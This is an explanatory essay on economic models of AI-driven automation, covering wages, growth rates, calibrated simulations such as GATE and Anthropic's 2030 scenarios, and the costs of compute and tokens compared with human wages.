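Automation first raises wages, since people can concentrate on the tasks that machines cannot do. Once machines can do more than 68% of tasks, the wage falls because too many people are sharing the few tasks left. At 90%, the nine units of machines are spread over nine-tenths of the tasks and the people over the other tenth, so every task gets the same amount of work. From then on, an extra person is worth exactly as much as an extra machine. The wage is by then three-quarters below its peak, even though a tenth of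 the tasks still need a human.

More machines would undo this. With 99 units of machines instead of nine, output at 90% automation is 55 and the wage is 30. Korinek and Suh simulate such a case, in which AI quickly takes over a large batch of tasks and leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, but once investment catches up, labour becomes scarce again and wages rise in line with output.

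Once machines can do every task, however, more investment cannot make labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh consider full automation likely if the brain's finite capacity limits how complex a human task can be. If there is no such limit, wages can rise forever as long as enough very hard tasks remain, but they eventually collapse if too few do. When workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of the most skilled workers may earn more and more while most people's work loses its value.

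Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario reaches full automation within 20 years. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection of growth predictions, reports that growth in this scenario is about 18% a year and that wages fall by about 85%. Korinek and Suh describe growth as ten times that of a business-as-usual scenario, which resembles the past century in rich countries, and say this applies especially when full automation takes only five years. The collection reports that output doubles every four years in that faster scenario, or 19% a year, which is almost the same as in the baseline. The rates are probably similar because both economies follow the same rule once machines can do everything. So 18% is probably the growth rate at the end of the baseline scenario, and average growth over the 20 years would be lower.

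### Machines that copy themselves and machines that improve

With full automation, the whole economy grows like a stock of machine workers whose output funds its expansion. The growth rate is the saving rate times the yearly output per dollar of machines, minus the rate at which machines wear out.

Capital in the US today is worth about two and a half years of output, which is about 40 cents of output a year per dollar of capital. If that ratio held after full automation, and people saved 20% of output while 5% of capital wore out each year, the economy would grow at 3% a year. For it to grow at 18%, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.15 of output a year, or people would have to save about 58% of output.

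Trammell and Korinek distinguish machines that replicate themselves from machines that improve themselves. Replication alone gives a constant growth rate, whether low or high. If the machines also get better, the rate keeps rising. Doubling their yearly output per dollar from 40 to 80 cents raises growth from 3% to 11%, and doubling it again raises growth to 27%. Aghion and colleagues show that in this case steady technical progress makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially, although output stays finite at any date. The progress can come entirely from outside the model, so this acceleration does not require AI to do research.

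Aghion and colleagues find that if machines also do all the research, output becomes infinite in finite time. In their equation, technology improves each year by capital multiplied by A^φ, where A is the level of technology. The result holds for any φ above zero, including values below 1, which fit the assumption of weak intelligence feedback, because the runaway growth also depends on economic feedback.

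In Restrepo's model, when AGI does the essential scientific work, technology improves at a steady exponential rate even if the population shrinks, and growth does not become infinite. But the model assumes that compute grows at a rate that doesn't depend on output, so a richer economy does not build chips any faster. This removes the feedback loop that drives the other paper's result. Whether research by machines leads to runaway growth therefore depends on how investment in compute responds to output, and the two papers make different assumptions about that response.

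### An economy that adds people and compute together

Restrepo's main model concerns production rather than research. He assumes that every kind of work takes a finite amount of compute, counting the energy and machinery needed for physical work, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He divides work into *bottleneck* and *supplementary* work. Bottleneck work must expand or become infinitely valuable for the economy to grow without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, logistics and national security. Supplementary work can stay the same while everything else grows, without its price rising excessively. He suggests the arts, hospitality, design, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics as examples.

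In the long run machines come to do every bottleneck task, though people may work alongside them. The number of people is fixed while compute keeps growing, so a bottleneck task that depended on people alone would hold back the economy, and it would be profitable to put compute on that task as well. This applies even to the bottleneck tasks people are relatively best at, which the usual argument about trade between countries would leave to them.

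From then on, people and compute each add to output separately instead of making each other more valuable. Suppose an economy has 1,000 units of compute and 100 workers, and replacing each worker takes 2 units. The workers are then worth 200 units, or 17% of the total of 1,200. If compute grows tenfold, they still earn what 200 units earn, but this is now 2% of the total. Each worker's wage stays the same, while the labour share approaches zero as compute keeps growing. People who do supplementary work earn even less than the cost of the compute that could replace them, because otherwise someone would have replaced them.

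Restrepo finds that average wages end up higher than before AGI, while Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse. These results do not have to conflict. In the table above, the wage after full automation equals the wage before any automation, but it is less than a quarter of the peak, which is a collapse for workers who earned the peak wage.

His results describe a limit, and the economy may be far from it. He puts the world's computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second, based on an estimate from 2023, and the human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. By these figures, all the world's computers equalled 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match eight billion people, capacity would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. Better software could shorten this, and chips sold since 2023 have already added some of the capacity needed.

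### The case for weak links

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to weak links. Jones and Tonetti make the most detailed argument that weak links would keep growth moderate, but their paper is a preliminary draft, and they warn that the numbers may change.

In their model, a firm switches from people to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself produces no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps getting better while people improve slowly. They estimate that in the US private business sector since 1950, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. If machines had kept doing only their 1950 tasks, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

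To get these numbers, they needed the share of tasks that machines did each year. No statistical office records this, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and the resulting series rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They call the measurement heroic. If the true pace of automation was half the estimate, the minimum advantage of machines drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The main historical finding therefore depends on ChatGPT's estimates, which may well be roughly right but are hard to check.

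Their evidence that σ is low is better. A review of many studies puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because the capital-labour elasticity also includes firms' ability to respond to prices by changing which tasks machines do. For example, a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

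To project future growth, they add research to the model, so that automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If machines keep improving as fast as they have across the private sector as a whole, growth reaches 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this fast case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones updates the fast case to 13% growth in 2040.

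A model built to show how weak links restrain growth can still produce double-digit growth within 15 years. However, its fast case starts with growth of more than 4%, about twice the actual rate.

Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last few tasks. Machines may eventually do all of them, leave 3% to people forever, or approach full automation without reaching it. In the slow case, the three economies look the same for the next 75 years, so current growth figures can't be used to distinguish them. After that, growth explodes in one economy and slows in another to the rate at which people improve, assumed to be 0.5% a year.

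### Elasticity or pace?

Most of the argument is about the size of σ. *AI and explosive growth redux*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a value equivalent to 0.61, and growth in its simulation can exceed 20% when machines do only 30% of tasks. Making half of GDP unlimited multiplies output by 2.9 with that value, but by only 1.35 with Jones and Tonetti's 0.3.

Over longer periods, though, σ matters less than the pace of automation. As long as the labour share is stable, automation in Jones and Tonetti's model adds roughly x / (1 − σ) to yearly growth, where x is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Their series implies an x of 1.7% since 1950, so automation contributed about 2.5% a year with σ at 0.3. Raising σ to 0.5 would increase that contribution to only 3.5%. If machines took over tasks four times as fast, it would rise to 10%, provided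 that investment kept up.

A blog reply to their paper, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), also argues that the pace matters most. Its author expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Once human labour is no longer the weak link, the value of σ for human tasks would no longer matter. Some limits, such as energy, would remain, but machines can help build power stations.

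The reply is right about where the disagreement lies. Jones and Tonetti derive the future pace partly from a curve that describes how hard each remaining task is for machines. They fit the curve to data from four dates between 1950 and 2023, when each machine did a narrow set of tasks. If one general-purpose system could learn most of the remaining tasks at about the same time, a curve fitted to looms, tractors and spreadsheets would be of little use for predicting the pace.

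The evidence for robots by 2030 is much weaker. The reply cites the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete in tests by the evaluation group METR, but those tasks are cognitive, and the reply simply claims that the trend extends to physical ones. It also describes the remaining problems in robot hardware as fairly ordinary engineering, but ordinary engineering can take a long time. For self-driving cars, Jones counts more than 20 years from the 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

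A task model can't resolve this dispute, because the difficulty of the remaining tasks is something that its builder has to put in.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Imas and another economist, Ben Moll, accept that AI is improving explosively and that standard theory allows explosive growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, nonetheless consider growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely in advanced economies. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, while stressing that the uncertainty is enormous and that this is not a forecast. (Moll and Imas have also bet money on growth staying below 15%.)

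In their view, double-digit growth requires five things to be true together:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Somebody can afford to buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

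The last two seem weaker than the others. A cyber incident that destroys 2% of output lowers growth for one year. To hold growth at 10% in an economy that would otherwise grow at 12%, the damage would have to increase by about 2% of output every year. Very fast growth also does not require automated research, since the economy in Hanson's model grows by 45% a year without it.

Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, and most people would already consider that doubling a huge change. At 16.6% a year, the economy would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. This comparison is a useful check on casual claims of 15% growth. It is less convincing as an argument against fast growth, because people judge how rich they could plausibly become from a lifetime of 2% growth.

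The formula gives a stronger reason to take their baseline seriously. With σ at 0.5 and everyone staying in their current work, output doubles only if tasks worth half of GDP can be done in unlimited amounts. With σ at 0.3, the share rises to about 80%. Even 4–5% growth for 15 years, which would roughly double output, would therefore need a great deal of automation or many people moving to new work. This supports their first condition. The second depends on which goods and services people want when machine products are nearly free.

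### Checking the machines' work

Some human work, such as checking what a machine writes, exists only because machines do the rest. Suppose a report takes a person an hour to write and 12 minutes to check. However fast a machine writes, one person can't approve more than five reports an hour. If the person has to rewrite one report in five, each report takes 24 minutes on average and the rate is 2.5 an hour. If only one in fifty needs rewriting, the rate rises to about 4.5, and perfect reports would bring it to five if the person still checked them all. Better AI thus adds less and less to the rate unless it also changes how people check.

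Firms can reorganise work so that people check it less often. If AI does ten one-hour tasks that feed into each other, and a 20-minute check of the final result catches the errors that matter, a person spends 20 minutes on ten hours of work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models AI that carries out several steps in a row. In the paper's data, the steps AI performs cluster in chains, and AI is more likely to perform a step if it performs the one next to it. Jobs use AI less when the steps suited to AI are scattered among steps that are not.

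Demirer and colleagues find that human steps scattered through a chain of work can keep AI out of steps it could do, so a list of tasks that AI is able to perform overstates how much it will perform. But if AI becomes good enough to do one awkward step in the middle, a firm can hand over the whole chain, and the gain is much larger than that step's share of the work. They therefore find that productivity does not rise in proportion to the quality of AI, an effect that a model with a fixed list of tasks and weights does not capture.

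How long human checking remains a bottleneck depends on why people do it. If a computer can test the result, as with much software, a machine can do the checking. If the law requires a doctor or an engineer to sign, the check will stay until the law changes, even if it doesn't improve the work. Other cases fall in between, where people check because nobody yet knows how often the machine is wrong. They would probably check less as its track record grew.

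### Which tasks would really hold output back

Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to do for at least several more decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. These tasks are hard to automate for different reasons, which affects how long they would hold back growth.

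Rewiring is hard for robots, and an economy that is building factories and data centres needs a lot of it, so it is a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense. Buyers do not care who does the work, so the bottleneck would last only until someone built a robot that could do it for less than an electrician charges. People may always work as athletes, because a robot that runs faster than any human would not replace the Olympics. But sport is not a bottleneck, because the rest of the economy can grow many times over without more athletes.

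Care and teaching are hard cases because buyers may want both a good result and a human being. Restrepo doubts that they would insist on the human, and asks whether anyone would still prefer a human therapist to an AI one that knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is always available. In his model, a machine can make up for the lack of a human touch by using more compute. This assumes that enough quality can always compensate, which seems plausible for a diagnosis but less so for company in old age. Korinek and Suh consider a society that reserves enough "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, for people. Like Hanson, they find that wages can then keep growing.

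Whether such services slow growth depends on how people's spending changes as machine products get cheaper. If σ is below 1, people spend an ever larger share of their income on the human services, and growth in total output slows towards the growth of those services. If σ is above 1, spending shifts to the machine products, and the services do not put a ceiling on growth. The history of food, manufactured goods and computers favours the first pattern. But these were familiar products, and people eventually had as much of them as they wanted, whereas machines could also produce things that nobody can buy today. Jones and Tonetti tried a version of their model in which people invent new kinds of goods. They report that many of the predictions were the same, but they left that version for future work.

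Spending can also shift from consumption to investment, which most task models leave out. The models of Jones and Tonetti and of Aghion and colleagues have a single kind of output that people can either consume or turn into machines, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers limits the construction of chip factories as much as it limits childcare. In reality, a chip factory needs engineers, electricians and power, but hardly any kindergarten teachers. If machines could do everything needed to build more machines, machine production could multiply while human services grew slowly or not at all. In Hanson's model, the economy grows by about 31% a year even though people keep jobs worth 5% of output.

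That would happen only if the owners of the machines kept investing their profits in more machines instead of spending them on the human services whose price is rising.

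## Simulations fitted to economic data

Task models show how growth depends on the pace of automation, but modellers still have to supply that pace. In a calibrated simulation, they assign a number to every parameter, where possible choosing values that make the model reproduce known facts, such as the share of income that workers earn today. A computer then calculates output, wages and investment year by year. Modellers can change a single assumption and run the simulation again to find out how much the result depends on it.

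There is no data yet for some parameters because they describe AI that nobody has built. One of the main simulations lets users choose these values, another compares three scenarios, and a third draws the values at random and reports the spread of results.

### From compute to automation to output

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model is based on the idea that AI systems trained with more compute can do more tasks, which later simulations still use. Its key parameter, the "FLOP gap" (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), is how much more training compute AI needs to do every task than to start having a significant effect on the economy, counted in powers of ten. If the gap is four and training compute grows tenfold a year, AI goes from its first significant effect to full automation in four years. The model also included intelligence feedback, because it let AI take over research on chips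 and software.

*GATE* (2025), by Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, models a whole economy around the FLOP gap. In its main feedback loop, part of the output from automated tasks pays for more compute.

In the model, compute used to train a larger system widens the range of tasks that AI can do, while compute used for inference adds "digital workers" to those tasks. One can partly replace the other. In an example from the paper, a system that uses a hundred times as much compute on a hard task performs as if it had received ten times as much training. Digital workers and people are perfect substitutes within any task that AI can do, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1.

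An imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions. In the basic version, the planner knows how AI will develop and maximises what people can consume over time. The results therefore describe what a well-run economy could do, which may be much more than real investors would fund.

Several frictions slow the loop down. About 30% of the compute stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and expanding the stock quickly costs more per unit because chip factories and their suppliers take time to grow. For illustration, suppose the exponent in *GATE*'s cost formula is 3 and its adjustment time is one year. Each unit of new compute then costs 1.3 times the basic price if the amount added equals 30% of the existing stock, which is just enough to replace what is lost. It costs 2.3 times the basic price if the amount added equals the whole stock, and seven times if it equals three times the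 stock. The planner therefore spreads the expansion over more years.

Total compute also has a limit, because computers give off heat. Restrepo uses an estimate that puts that limit at about six billion times the world's capacity in 2023, so it hardly matters for the transition.

*GATE* models intelligence feedback in an unusual way, with money as the input to chip and software research and no distinction between work done by people and by AI systems. AI therefore speeds up this research mainly by making the economy richer, which lets the planner spend more on it. The model holds technology outside AI constant, so AI cannot speed up discoveries in medicine or materials.

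If research yields less, the whole loop slows down. If spending must rise 1% for each 1% gain in efficiency to keep up the same pace, a tenfold increase in spending eventually produces a tenfold gain. If it must rise 2%, the same increase produces only about a threefold gain. Training compute then grows more slowly, AI takes longer to cross the FLOP gap, and there is less extra output to invest.

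Users can also reduce research investment in the model by limiting how much of the benefit the planner counts. Real firms invest less in research than would be best for everyone because competitors copy their discoveries and capture part of the benefit. Erdil and colleagues warn that without this setting the model may have a "substantial upward bias". Another setting makes the planner unsure whether AI will ever do all tasks, which leads to more cautious investment. A third prevents workers from changing tasks when AI takes over theirs. Erdil and colleagues expect this to have only a modest effect on growth, probably because machines end up doing every task in the model.

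With so many settings, *GATE* is better suited to comparing assumptions than to producing one forecast.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) simulates the US economy month by month up to 2030. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Because Anthropic sells AI, it has an interest in people expecting large effects from it, and one of the paper's inputs comes from data on how people use Claude. But the equations are public, and outside economists commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

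The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62% of workers, and AI affects only their tasks. Everyone else, from electricians to cooks, keeps doing the same work as before. In mid-2026, by the paper's estimates, AI can help with 14% of all the work people do and is actually used for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. The three scenarios start from these figures and differ in what happens next:

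| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
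| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, against the path without AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, against the path without AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

AI's direct effect on productivity is roughly the product of the first three rows and the labour share. In the substantial scenario, this is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 × 0.6, or about 3%, where 0.45 is the 57% gain expressed as a logarithm. GDP rises by more because machines become more useful and investors build more of them.

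In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would be without AI. By ordinary growth accounting, this contributes more to the 32% rise in GDP than the direct productivity gain does. In the paper, the capital stock is about 3.5 times annual GDP, so the extra capital is worth roughly two years of GDP. Investors would have to add it in three and a half years, on top of normal investment. Even the substantial scenario needs extra capital worth about half a year of GDP.

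### What happens to the workers

When AI takes over cognitive tasks, demand for workers falls in those occupations and rises in others, because tasks are complements. For example, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, cheaper design and paperwork raise the demand for construction workers. If workers could switch occupations freely, they would all end up earning the same wage.

The model has two obstacles to this. Cognitive wages fall only gradually, closing half the gap to the market-clearing level each year, so firms lay people off. Laid-off workers then struggle to find work in the other group of occupations. In US data for 2010–19, 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it outside the cognitive occupations. From this share and the flow in the opposite direction, Korinek and colleagues estimate that looking for work in the other group is 17% as effective as looking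 in one's own. They lower this to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one, since managers and professionals switch less often than office staff, and many displaced workers would be searching at once. These lower figures are assumptions, because AI has not yet displaced large numbers of workers.

In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by 21.5% between mid-2026 and 2030, and 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed. Total labour income is almost the same as it would be without AI, since workers get 45% of an economy that is 32% larger. Nearly all the additional income goes to the owners of capital, who earn 81% more.

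Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about wages. If cognitive wages adjust at once, they fall 42% below where they would be without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed. If wages adjust very slowly, they end up 3% above that level, and unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 24%. So the model gives a fairly clear idea of these workers' total loss, but a much less clear idea of whether it comes through lower pay or lost jobs.

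The supply of capital matters even more. In the main runs, the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% rise in what capital earns. The extreme scenario changes as follows with other values:

| Extra capital per 1% rise in its earnings | GDP above the path without AI | Average wage, against the path without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | −9% |
| 3% | 32% | +10% |
| 6% | 37% | +18% |
| Unlimited | 43% | +30% |

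If capital is slow to arrive, owners can charge more for it, and their gain comes partly out of wages. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that 3% is more than five years of saving at historical rates would supply. They chose it because computing equipment attracts investment from around the world and takes only a year or two to build. If chip factories or power took longer, the average worker could lose from the same technology.

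### Which assumptions produce the 15%

The paper includes an exact solution for the case without unemployment, so each input can be changed separately. With the extreme inputs, GDP is about 43% above the path without AI. Lowering the productivity gain on each task from 123% to 57% reduces this only to about 35%, while lowering the share of all work done by AI from 30% to 12% reduces it to about 14%. How much work AI takes over therefore matters far more than how much better it does each task. Even when the saving on a task is modest, investors add machines to do it and the workers can do something else.

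The 15% growth rate also depends on timing, because the share of work that AI can affect and the share actually done with AI both follow S-shaped curves that are near their steepest in 2030. If the curves are extended beyond the paper's horizon, AI takes over another 13% of all work in 2029, 12% in 2030, 9% in 2031 and 5% in 2032. Growth would therefore probably slow again unless robots took over physical work, a possibility the model excludes.

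### Does the extreme scenario need self-improving AI?

The equations contain very little intelligence feedback. Research receives a given share of GDP, so an economy that is 5% larger has a 5% larger research budget, which raises productivity growth from 1% a year to about 1.05%. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI. Better ideas also do not improve AI. Korinek and colleagues set AI's progress as an input and describe the gains from self-improvement as "hard-coded" into the productivity gain per task.

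However, *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's public guide to the model, describes the extreme scenario as one that "would likely require recursively self-improving AI", along with quick adoption. No calculation supports this statement, and "self-improving" could include feedback too weak to sustain an acceleration. Still, the statement is a reason not to treat 15% growth by 2030 as the central case when assuming weak intelligence feedback.

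That leaves the substantial scenario, in which GDP is 8.3% above the path without AI and grows by 5.4%, faster than the 4.7% the US reached in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom. Firms could also adopt AI faster than this scenario assumes, even without self-improvement. If they used AI for 60% of the work it can affect, as in the extreme scenario, and the other inputs stayed as they are in the substantial scenario, GDP would be about 14% above the path without AI, again ignoring unemployment.

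Weak feedback would mainly slow AI's progress, and AI could still reach the extreme scenario's abilities later. If the same 32% gain took ten years, it would add a little under 3 percentage points to annual growth, bringing it to about 5%. The gain would probably be larger, because investors and workers would have more time to adjust.

Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) raises the same problem of missing buyers as Imas, because the model calculates GDP only from what the economy can produce. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this gap. It is serious in a scenario with 12% unemployment and makes the 32% look optimistic. Some reviewers of the draft regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress.

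### AI as a tool and AI as a worker

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) looks further ahead, from 2025 to 2045, and compares two extremes. In "Tool World", AI only helps people with their work and research. In "Agent World", AI agents can fully replace workers and researchers, and firms get more agents by buying more compute. Agent World is meant to show the upper end of the possible gains, so Sytsma assumes that AI is safe and that the transition causes no disruption.

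On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World. Agent World's total growth rate is typically 4–6%. Tool World also has AI, which adds only about 0.2 points to its growth, so the gap slightly understates Agent World's advantage over an economy without AI.

The difference in growth also varies widely around the average, with a long tail of large values. In half of the runs it is less than 2.6 points. A constant difference of 2.6 points would make Agent World about two-thirds larger than Tool World after 20 years, and one of 3.8 points would make it about twice as large. Yet Sytsma reports that Agent World's GDP in 2045 is three, 3.6 or nearly four times Tool World's, depending on the passage. These ratios are probably higher because a few extreme runs dominate the average, including some in which Agent World is larger by several orders of magnitude. In about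 2% of runs, Tool World grows faster, because the agents are inefficient and there is too little compute to run many of them.

Much of this spread comes from the random inputs. An agent does the work of one to ten people, society spends 0.3% to 10% of GDP on compute, and the number of agents that a unit of compute can support varies by a factor of a thousand. Sytsma finds that the number of agents per unit of compute and the spending on compute best predict the growth difference. Growth depends on how many agents the economy can afford to run, even when they can do everything a worker can.

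Intelligence feedback is harder to separate out. Agents do research that improves general technology, which raises output and so pays for more compute. Sytsma also includes a "self-replication" effect, in which each unit of compute supports more agents as compute gets cheaper, starting between 2026 and 2030. The price of compute falls by 15% a year in every run, to about 4% of its 2025 level by 2045. As a result, a unit of compute supports 26 times as many agents in 2045 as in 2025 at the strongest setting, and 1.4 times as many at the weakest. Because every run includes some of this effect, the 3.8 points are not an estimate of what happens when AI cannot help to improve AI.

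Much of the fast growth comes from runs in which agents do nearly all research. When agents make up more than 90% of researchers, Agent World's growth advantage by 2045 exceeds 15 percentage points a year, but a share of 10–50% raises growth only slightly. Under weak intelligence feedback, the median advantage of 2.6 points is therefore a more useful guide than the average, and even the median may be too high.

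### Comparing the simulations

| | *GATE* | Korinek and colleagues | Sytsma, Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Open-ended, world economy | To 2030, United States | 2025–2045, advanced economies |
| Feedback | Economic; larger budgets speed up chip and software research | Almost none; AI progress is an input | Economic, plus self-replicating agents |
| Compute supply | Grows with investment; fast expansion costs more | Not separate from other capital, which grows 3% for each 1% rise in its earnings | 0.3–10% of GDP a year; price falls 15% a year |
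| Substitution | Perfect within tasks that AI can do, weak between tasks | Elasticity of 0.5 between tasks | AI agents fully replace workers |
| Growth | Depends on the settings | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% in the year to 2030 | Typically 4–6% a year |

Sytsma finds growth of 4–6% with agents that can replace any worker, while Korinek and colleagues find 15% with AI that does 30% of human work. Part of the gap arises because Sytsma's figure is an average over 20 years and the 15% is for a single year on the steep part of a curve. The rest comes from the supply of machines. Sytsma's economy spends a limited share of its output on compute, which in many runs pays for few agents. Korinek and colleagues let capital of every kind expand as soon as its earnings rise, with no separate limit on chips or power.

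*GATE* is the only one of the three in which building compute quickly makes it more expensive. In Sytsma's model, the price of compute falls by the same percentage every year even if society spends 10% of GDP on it. A surge in demand could slow or temporarily reverse that fall, which would leave firms with fewer agents when they most wanted them.

### Why fitting the past is not enough

All three simulations match some facts about the present economy, partly because their builders chose parameters to make them match. In Korinek and colleagues' model, 23% of unemployed people find a job each month in normal times, compared with 22% in the data. This is a reason to trust the model's description of an ordinary labour market, but such a market has never had to absorb a fifth of all cognitive workers. Erdil and colleagues set the initial share of automated tasks so that spending on compute matches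 its actual share of GDP. Because they chose that share to produce the match, the match does not test the rest of the model.

Existing data on AI cover only a small part of the range of scenarios. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of human work, more than 20 times the estimated 1.4% in mid-2026. Elasticities and job-switching rates could be quite different at 30% than at 1.4%, and no data from before 2026 would show the difference.

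The modest, substantial and extreme scenarios also fit the past almost equally well. They start from the same point, differ by only a few tenths of a per cent of GDP before mid-2026, and diverge mostly after 2027. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities, adoption and productivity gains are rising, though other economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

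*GATE*'s setting for an uncertain planner illustrates the same problem. The planner considers several curves that link compute to automation. They are identical at first, but all except one flatten before AI can do every task. The planner can rule out a curve only after AI has passed the point where that curve flattens.

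## Price records: what machine labour costs beside a human wage

Firms replace a worker when the total cost of having a machine do the work falls below the wage. That cost includes computing, failed attempts, the time people spend checking results and connecting the system to the rest of the business. Price lists cover only the computing, which is the easiest part to measure but often not the largest.

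### A brain's worth of computing

Nobody sells a machine that can do everything a person can, but one can estimate its price from the amount of computing a human brain does. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating that amount. He concluded that 10^15 operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at less than 10%. Even a single method, comparing communication inside the brain with communication inside computers, gave about 10^14 by one measure and up to 3 × 10^17 by another.

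The $60,000 that Erdil and Besiroglu count for three years of one chip, Nvidia's H100, comes to $2.28 an hour. A machine that needs 10^15 operations a second uses 0.625 of a chip and so costs $1.43 an hour. For other estimates of the brain, the cost rises in proportion:

| Operations a second | H100 chips | Cost per hour | Cost of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 0.6 | $1.43 | $2,900 |
| 10^16 | 6 | $14 | $28,500 |
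| 10^17 | 63 | $143 | $285,000 |
| 10^18 | 625 | $1,430 | $2.9 million |

A firm that rents chips can replace the $2.28 with the rental price. At $2 per chip-hour, the first two rows become $1.25 and $12.50 an hour, and at $4 they become $2.50 and $25.

The last column covers roughly a full-time working year. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of $15,000 is for a machine that runs all 8,760 hours of the year, more than four times as long as a person works. If firms can keep the machine busy day and night, that figure overstates the cost of replacing one worker by the same factor, and explosive growth would be easier to reach in their model than they calculate. Physical work costs more because it also requires a robot. They mention industrial welding robots at around $100,000 each, which adds $3.80 an hour over three years of continuous use, more than the computing in the first row.

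There are good reasons not to rely on the table. Carlsmith estimated how much computing power could be enough with the right software, which may be very hard to write. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the first AI systems that can replace people to need substantially more computing power than a brain. Later systems could need less, because evolution probably did not find the most efficient design.

Operations per second are also a poor measure of how well a chip can run AI agents, because memory and communication between chips matter too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in operations grew only 2.6-fold.

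### Three prices that move differently

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, and list a *price per token*. The *price of a fixed level of performance* is what a buyer pays for the cheapest model that reaches, say, a given test score. The *price per completed task* depends on the price per token, how many tokens the model uses and how often it succeeds.

The price of a token and the cost of a task can move in opposite directions. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the cost of reaching that score fell roughly threefold. Since the number of tokens fell almost ninefold, each token must have become nearly three times as expensive.

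*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collects 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token of a given model fell by about 7% a year, while the average price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. The models on sale were also getting better, so Zhu used 4,605 benchmark scores to place models on a single scale of capability, then estimated how much more a capable model costs than a weaker one in the same period. With capability held constant, the price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%).

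Half of that fall came in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. It also depends on which benchmarks are included. Newer models may have seen some benchmark questions in training, and leaving out six suspect benchmarks reduces the annual fall to 29%. Leaving them out hardly changes the ranking of models, but the index depends on how much better each new model is.

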